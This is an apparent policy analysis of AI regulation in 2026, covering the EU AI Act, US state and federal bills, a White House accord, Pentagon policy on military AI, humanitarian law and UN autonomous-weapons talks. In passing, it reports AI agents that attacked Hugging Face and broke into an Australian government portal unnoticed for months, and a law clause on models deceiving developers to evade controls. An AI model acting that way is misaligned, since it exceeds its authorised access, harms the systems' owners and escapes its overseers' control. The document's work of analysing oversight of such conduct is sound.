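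Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, holds developers responsible for what their AI agents do, even when the agents act independently. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to a newer case, in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The principle is sensible, but Clayton didn't point to a law that makes developers liable for such incidents.

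### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives company safety frameworks their strongest legal backing. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this category. Those developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that helps companies show compliance lists four risks they must assess, including cyber offence, the risk that a model could enable large and sophisticated attacks. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

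Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give an outside body legal authority to check what companies do, provided the Commission has staff who can use them.

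The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and it is at best unclear whether the Act covers a model like that.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French army used a Mistral model to rank targets, the Act would not regulate that use, but Mistral would still have duties under the Act for any version it sells to civilians. The EU's reasoning is that national security is the responsibility of its member states and that international law is better suited to regulating war.

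### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A promise in the framework is therefore enforceable for as long as it stays there. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons. For example, a company that ignored its pledge to pause could be penalized under this law, but it could avoid the penalty by openly removing the pledge first.

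Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition leaves out most of what happened in the summer of 2026. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare portal incidents. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that clause, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, including the Pentagon's.

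New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier model bill in spring 2026, shortly before the first big federal draft.

The Trump administration has tried to hold back such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

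### The White House accord

The main commitment on frontier AI safety at federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise that executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of controls and audits. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and submit to independent outside review and board oversight.

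That summary lists cyber, biological and chemical risks, but not military use. The companies promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not cover an attack that somebody intended.

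Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* concludes that the accord seems to carry no legal force. A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. After Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon, the president's anger is a real but unpredictable deterrent.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Clayton as its head. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The conservative outlet RedState reported in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the force, at its first meeting, asked the president's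 science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The force has 120 days to make its recommendations, until about 1 February 2027.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This goes beyond self-governance because someone outside the company will review its work, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. In October, El Cronista found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

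An earlier executive order, from June, asks developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but this is also voluntary. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. The administration can therefore act forcefully when it chooses, but there is no statute from which developers could learn in advance when to expect it.

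### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would supply one. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Set safety standards, limit how fast capabilities grow, make developers liable for their models' unintended acts |
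| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before the release of each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Require audits and incident reports, but no federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues, who plainly want regulation, think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor, said Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The act's liability rule would largely solve the problem of intent, because Hugging Face could claim damages from OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI had meant the agents to attack.

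Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is a serious weakness, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The model that attacked Hugging Face was used only internally, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis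 on the forum LessWrong, points out that the orders would have covered such models.

The July bill also defined incidents more broadly than California does. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, without requiring an injury. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, according to another LessWrong analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, so if the period began when a company discovered the incident, its report would have been due on 14 August, 27 days before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and someone there would still have had to tell the Australians.

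Trahan's 19 November revision lets stricter state laws stand, whereas the original would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Obernolte has not signed on to her version.

None of the three proposals seems to limit military use. Hashim and colleagues describe duties for developers but none for the armed forces. The stated purpose of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* is to oversee frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A regulator that blocked a model before release might keep it from the Pentagon for a while, though the published descriptions don't make clear whether a version built for the military would need approval. Once a model was approved, the Commerce Department would have no say in whether an officer used it to rank buildings in Iran.

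### Prospects

No bill will get far before January, when a new Congress takes office and unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has repeatedly rejected AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted and every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Writing a bill that Trump is willing to sign would probably be easier.

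Incident reporting looks like the best candidate. Clayton is considering it, all three proposals seem to include it or something close to it, and the companies have not fought it in principle. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes a Silicon Valley congressman who thinks disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. Smaller bills might move as well:

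- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents.
- The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would help companies share information about AI threats, as a similar law has done for cyber threats for a decade, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).

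The last of these deals most directly with criminal misuse. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can open an OpenAI account the same day, and Anthropic can currently choose whether to warn anyone.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic now both ask for binding rules. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and earlier in the year it published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" for companies that want to sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists its requirements together when they have to be met in sequence, because the most important ones rely on evaluation methods "that do not yet exist". The same objection applies to the Super Intelligence Force's deadline of 31 December, because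 a company can hire an auditor by then but the auditor will have no agreed standard to audit against.

Dario Amodei's proposal goes further. In "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", published on 30 November, he outlined a law that would include:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies
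- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor

He also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build such AI first. Greg Casar, the congressman who questioned Anthropic about its intrusions, replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

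The rule on internal use addresses the right problem, since the worst intrusions of 2026 happened before the models were released. But none of the measures that Common Dreams lists would limit the armed forces. This is a little surprising, since the man proposing them refused the Pentagon's terms partly because surveillance law had not kept up with AI. His proposal would make a future Anthropic safer, but it would not help the company defend its two red lines.

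Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes in a September paper she co-wrote that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil liberties. She also thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The government's power to block a model would be one such tool, and all three bills include it.

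### Limits on the US military

The closest thing to an American law on military AI is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

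The directive applies only to weapon systems and does not cover cyber capabilities. Maven, which passed along the school in Minab as a target, recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so it falls outside the one policy written for military autonomy.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. In June Trump signed a national security memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards. The Pentagon's ability to change its own policy is a problem for any supplier that ties its red lines to that policy, as OpenAI's published contract does for autonomous weapons.

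Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves. The act for fiscal year 2026 added provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. In negotiations over the 2027 bill, attention has shifted to keeping advanced chips from China, which might slow a foreign military's use of AI but does not affect the American military's use.

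Surveillance law has changed slightly. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. The ruling concerns data that the government compels a company to provide, so it does not obviously address Amodei's main worry, which was data that the government buys.

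### Humanitarian law

International humanitarian law applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever software the attacker uses. Armies must distinguish civilians from military targets. They may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

The UN mission on Minab applied that last rule when it found that the US had failed to verify the school. The mission didn't need to decide whether AI was to blame, because the duty belongs to the people who plan the attack, and an army cannot transfer it to Maven, Palantir or Anthropic. The law is clearer on this point than any company's usage policy because it covers how well people checked the target, not only whether a person gave the final order.

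The law of war is hard to enforce. A state normally investigates its own soldiers, and the Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes, but neither the US nor Iran is a member. Many states must also review the legality of new weapons before using them, but a program that ranks targets may not count as a weapon.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

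Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument". A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

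Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. That is true, and a mandate to draft something is new after a decade of discussion. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a treaty in 2028. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them.

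Support looks broader in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an agreement on autonomous weapons. The resolution is not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without wanting strict rules. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restrictions on the rest.

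Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did in the 1990s to ban landmines. They would get a stronger text more quickly, but probably without the countries that build most of the weapons, since the US, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

China says it favours banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they are running and that learn and expand their abilities on their own. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch could be acceptable under this definition.

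Even a strict treaty would leave out most of the best-documented military uses of AI. The treaty talks are about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but in Iran and Gaza, AI systems reportedly recommended targets and people approved them.

### Voluntary agreements between states

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, first held in The Hague in 2023, cover decision support. About 60 countries, including the US but not China, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the US nor China did. All these documents are voluntary, so the US decision not to endorse the latest one suggests it has become less willing even to state shared principles. A UN General Assembly resolution from December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military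 AI, which few governments had disputed.

In 2015, UN members endorsed eleven voluntary norms on hacking, including that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or knowingly let their territory be used for cyberattacks. The norms were written with hackers in mind, and the one on territory doesn't fit AI agents well. In June, an agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government site. OpenAI did not notice until August, so the US government can't have knowingly allowed it.

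The US and China have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something similar in October and compared it to the Cold War hotline with Moscow. A channel doesn't limit either country's use of AI, but it could prevent a disaster if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to work out within hours whether it was under attack. It would help only if the company knew what its agent had done and told Washington.

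### Checking compliance when systems are secret

If a government accepted a rule that a person must properly review every target an AI system proposes, outsiders could not watch the reviews on a classified network, but inspectors with security clearance could examine the records afterwards. They would need to read only a random sample. If 1 in 100 approvals broke the rule, a sample of 100 would include at least one violation 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95 per cent of the time. Central Command reported hitting 13,000 targets in Iran by early April, so 300 would be about 2 per cent of them.

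The sample is reliable only if the records are complete and accurate. To guard against tampering, the military could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and immediately give it to an outside body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it will no longer match the log if anyone later alters it. This would not detect approvals that were never logged. The log also doesn't record what someone was thinking, although an approval that took four seconds would strongly suggest that they gave it little thought.

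Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a successor at the Pentagon until that December. Congressional committees are harder to dismiss, but they depend on the Pentagon to send them documents. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. None of the three bills includes an equivalent for military AI.

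Checking another country's compliance is much harder. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy is largely a matter of software. A drone that waits for its pilot's approval during an inspection could choose its own targets after a software update, and it would look the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It banned weapons that are equally easy to hide but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

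Rules about results are easier to check than rules about procedure. The UN mission reached its conclusions about Minab without the Pentagon's records, because a destroyed school is visible from space and the missiles left debris. Outsiders can often establish that an attack hit civilians, even if they never learn which software proposed the target, but they will rarely be able to confirm that a person exercised judgement beforehand, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon have all promised.
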